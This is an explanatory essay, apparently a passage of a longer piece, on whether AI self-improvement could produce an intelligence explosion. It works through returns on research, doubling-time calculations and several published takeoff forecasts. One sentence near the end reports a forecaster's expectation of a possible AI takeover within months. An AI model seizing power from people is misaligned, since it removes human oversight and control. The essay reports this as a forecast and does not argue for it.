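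Felten's evidence better supports a weaker claim, that ability can rise slowly while efficiency grows very rapidly. If each doubling of efficiency added 50 rating points, a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would add only about 500. But a system could still gain those 500 points within weeks if the doublings came quickly enough.

### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky calls the disputed quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI's improved thinking helps it improve its thinking further. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor this average, *k*, was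 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. They grew that slowly only because 0.6% of neutrons emerge after a delay. Without the delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which *k* is well below 1 and self-improvement fizzles. For example, if *w* units of thought produce log₁₀ *w* units of improvement, a million units produce 6. If the AI adds these 6 to its million and tries again, it gets 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In this scenario people could build an AI as clever as von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one.

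If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky cites Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is far above 1, an AI quickly becomes vastly more intelligent by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers. Yudkowsky argues for this case by pointing out that people achieved farming, science and computers without being able to reinvest the proceeds in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

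*Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 forum post, objects that the comparison with a reactor doesn't show how long an AI's cycle of improvement would take. It suggests ranking all possible improvements to an AI by how much they help for the effort they take, then dividing the list into tiers that each double the quality of the software. If each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, an AI that works twice as fast after each tier will double in quality at a steady pace. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles from tier to tier, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

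The post also estimates how fast the steady pace would be. Suppose that in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI becomes as productive as all the world's AI researchers together. In its first year it adds one year's worth of research to the existing 80, a gain of just over 1%. At that rate, its software would take more than half a century to double in quality. This assumes that quality rises in proportion to years of research. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software has actually been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. Part of that growth comes from the rising number of researchers, but the post's estimate is still far too slow for recent AI.

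Other kinds of software have improved more slowly. According to *Why AI may not foom*, three decades of research on compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times as fast. The post suggests that compilers have to handle so many kinds of program that no single improvement helps much on average. General intelligence might be hard to improve for the same reason.

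The pessimistic view, which some writers call the hard intelligence hypothesis, is that putting more resources, including intelligence itself, into making an AI more intelligent yields diminishing returns. Each AI in a series might then take longer to design its successor than its predecessor took to design it, or might achieve a smaller gain. AI could still become vastly superhuman, but getting there from human level would take longer than reaching human level from just below it.

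Benthall gives a reason to expect this for one important skill, prediction. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than the hardware allows. Benthall argues that a system can choose better starting assumptions intelligently only by learning from data, which have to come from outside. So self-improvement through software alone must eventually run out. Benthall does not consider the argument decisive, and it does not show how far today's systems are from these limits. If they are a million times less efficient than the hardware allows, their efficiency could still double about 20 times.

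### How long each doubling takes

When AI does all its own research on a fixed number of chips, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, and we can calculate by how much. The calculation ignores any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would slow progress.

1. Each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency *r* times, so to double efficiency once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
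2. Each doubling of efficiency thus takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous doubling.
3. After a doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they do this research in half the time.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling |
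|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With an *r* of 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and all further doublings, however many there are, would be over within 41 months of the start. With an *r* of 1, efficiency doubles once a year forever. With an *r* of 0.5, the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on, so efficiency grows linearly.

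These cases correspond to a growth law in which efficiency *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A*^(2 − 1/*r*).

### When *r* falls

Now suppose that *r* is 2 for ten doublings and 0.5 after that, because researchers have used up the easy improvements. The first doubling takes 12 months and the tenth takes 16 days. The first ten together take about 40 months and make the software 1,024 times as efficient. From then on, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The next five take about 33 months, and the five after that take about 88 years.

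The table shows what happens if the easy stretch is shorter or longer, with everything else unchanged:

| Easy doublings | Months until the easy stretch ends | Efficiency gain by then | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 32-fold | about 490-fold |
| 10 | 40 | 1,024-fold | about 79,000-fold |
| 20 | 41 | about a million-fold | about 2.5 billion-fold |

All three cases are identical for the first 34 months. Someone who measured *r* during that time would correctly get 2, which determines how fast AI improves within the easy stretch. They could still be wrong about the result after ten years by a factor of millions, because how far AI improves depends on how long the stretch is. The ten extra doublings in the last row take only about five weeks.

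The later doublings in the last row are unrealistically fast. The twentieth would take about 12 hours, and developers need longer than that to train and test a large model. If no doubling could take less than two weeks, the last ten would take 20 weeks instead of five, which is still very fast for a thousandfold gain.

A gradual decline in *r* would be easier to notice than a sudden drop, but only for someone who tracked how the doubling time was changing. The current speed alone would be misleading. As long as *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, so progress is fastest just as *r* falls to 1 and the explosion ends.

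The 88-year figure also depends on the number of chips staying fixed. If the supply of chips grows and *r* is 0.5, efficiency eventually grows at the same rate as the supply. Computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and if that continued, five doublings of efficiency would take less than four years. So the end of the easy stretch would stop an explosion driven by software alone, but AI could keep improving quickly as long as companies could keep adding chips.

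### Models with ceilings

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model was an early attempt to put these processes into one detailed simulation. It starts from an estimate of the computation needed to train an AGI, based on comparisons with the human brain. It then divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assumes that AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

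A key input is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and one that can do all of them. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years, or less if the automated tasks speed up research. In the model, as in the economists' equation, ideas get harder to find. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post comparing several such models, Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updating those figures moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecast is very sensitive to growth rates that people could measure over only a few years. Davidson did not intend the model as a good guide to what happens after AI has taken over all the research, when a ceiling would matter most.

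Two 2025 papers from Forethought focus on that later period. In the first, Daniel Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* could well be above 1, but that result doesn't establish how long the acceleration would last.

In the second paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how far an explosion would go. Their inputs are how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. In their model, an explosion is therefore likely to be large but likely to end before it becomes extreme.

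The distance to the limits is the weakest of these inputs. The researchers estimated it by asking people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the answers. In a reply to comments on the paper, Forethought accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. It could also give more weight to early fizzles if the range also extended lower. Experiments on current systems can narrow the estimates of *r*, but nobody has yet run an experiment that shows where the limits are.

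### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its own model in December 2025. The model has 33 inputs, some measured and many guessed. It forecasts when AI will take over all coding at a leading company, then match the company's best researcher, and finally become a superintelligence. The project defines a superintelligence as an AI that, in almost every kind of mental work, has a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over a typical professional.

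Unlike Forethought's model, this one emphasizes research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, experiments become the bottleneck, and faster coding helps less and less. Better taste still helps, because it gets more out of each experiment.

Whether taste alone can sustain an explosion depends on whether it improves faster than further improvements get harder, much like the race between researchers and harder ideas. Suppose a software improvement gives AI better taste, making each experiment worth 1.6 times as much as before. If the next improvement takes twice as much research as the last, it takes 1.25 times as long, so progress slows. If it takes only 1.4 times as much, it takes 0.88 times as long, so progress speeds up.

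With the AI Futures Project's median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, if only taste is improving. In the earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, the same ratio that an *r* of 2 gives for software efficiency. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about 26 months at the new ratio and about three months at the old one. But doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model.

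The simulations also include growing computing power, so progress rarely stops completely. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, superintelligence follows full automation of coding within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design and manufacturing, and partly because companies with huge amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

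The takeoff forecast is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project says this is the main reason its forecasters disagree about what happens after coding is automated. To estimate this rate, they looked at how fast AI has progressed from the level of weaker humans to that of the best on various measures. Research taste may not follow the same pattern, because the results of research decisions take longer to judge than those of most other tasks.

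The model also includes a limit to intelligence, but the project reports that this usually makes little difference before AI reaches superintelligence. That depends on assuming the limit is well above the human range. A limit just above the best researchers would affect the result a great deal.

An error in the timelines part of the *AI 2027* model shows how much rising difficulty matters. It implied that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. When ideas get harder to find, most of that effect fades. If *r* is 1 and research effort is already growing steadily, a one-time doubling of effort eventually leaves software only twice as efficient as it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate. Correcting this error and lowering the estimate of how much early AI speeds up research together accounted for about two years of a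 roughly five-year delay in the forecast for full automation of coding.

So many inputs may not be necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. These gains do not require AI to have better research taste than people. But the model extrapolates existing trends far into the future, so it gives no better evidence than the others about whether those trends will last.

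### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since the model appeared. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable goals had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, coding progress had nevertheless exceeded their more recent expectations. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

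In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways to estimate that date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. They had previously relied on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, but it was unclear what length would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. The new methods changed the forecasts only slightly.

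A much larger change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

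They then estimated in several ways when AI would reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
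| Extending the gain in research speed per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues now all expect this level in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods depend on recent figures from one company. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's own effect is only about 1.2-fold. The model behind the last row may also have the wrong structure, since it gave such a low probability to what happened, and discarding the simulations that don't fit cannot correct that. Lifland and colleagues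 looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

The METR report is still important evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but we can infer little from the current pace about how many more improvements will be easy. In the example with *r* at 2, progress after three easy doublings is the same whether two or seventeen more remain.

Other forecasters have also changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI's usefulness would rise fairly smoothly, but a smooth rise can also be steep. Ramez Naam remains sceptical, and made his case in a September guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence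 explosion?*, summarizes the post as concluding that an explosion is not imminent. Smith doubts that discussion of AI safety should centre on whether one will happen.

The disagreement was especially clear in a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, still much sooner than in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI to take another three decades.

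Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly on whether AI with a fixed pool of chips and data could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude before stalling. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence that it could. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole research process in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. Both agree that even Erdil's probability is high enough that the world needs a plan.

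Kokotajlo has also questioned his group's assumption that an early takeoff is likely to be a fast one. In the AI Futures Model, the simulations that automate coding soonest also tend to have the fastest takeoffs, because the same inputs speed up both. But a late takeoff could also be very fast. If AI takes longer to reach the threshold, companies will have far more chips by then, and the first methods to cross it may waste computing power, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

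Erdil's example of an explosion is ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. The simple model for a fixed number of chips shows how much software efficiency must rise to reach that pace if AI makes progress eight times as fast as soon as it takes over all the research. With an *r* of 2, efficiency must rise about sixfold, or less than three doublings. With an *r* of 1.2, it must rise about 240-fold, or nearly eight doublings, and *r* must not fall below 1.2 on the way. Both values of *r* are within most of the published ranges, so Erdil and Kokotajlo could look at the same estimates and still disagree about whether the easy stretch is long enough.
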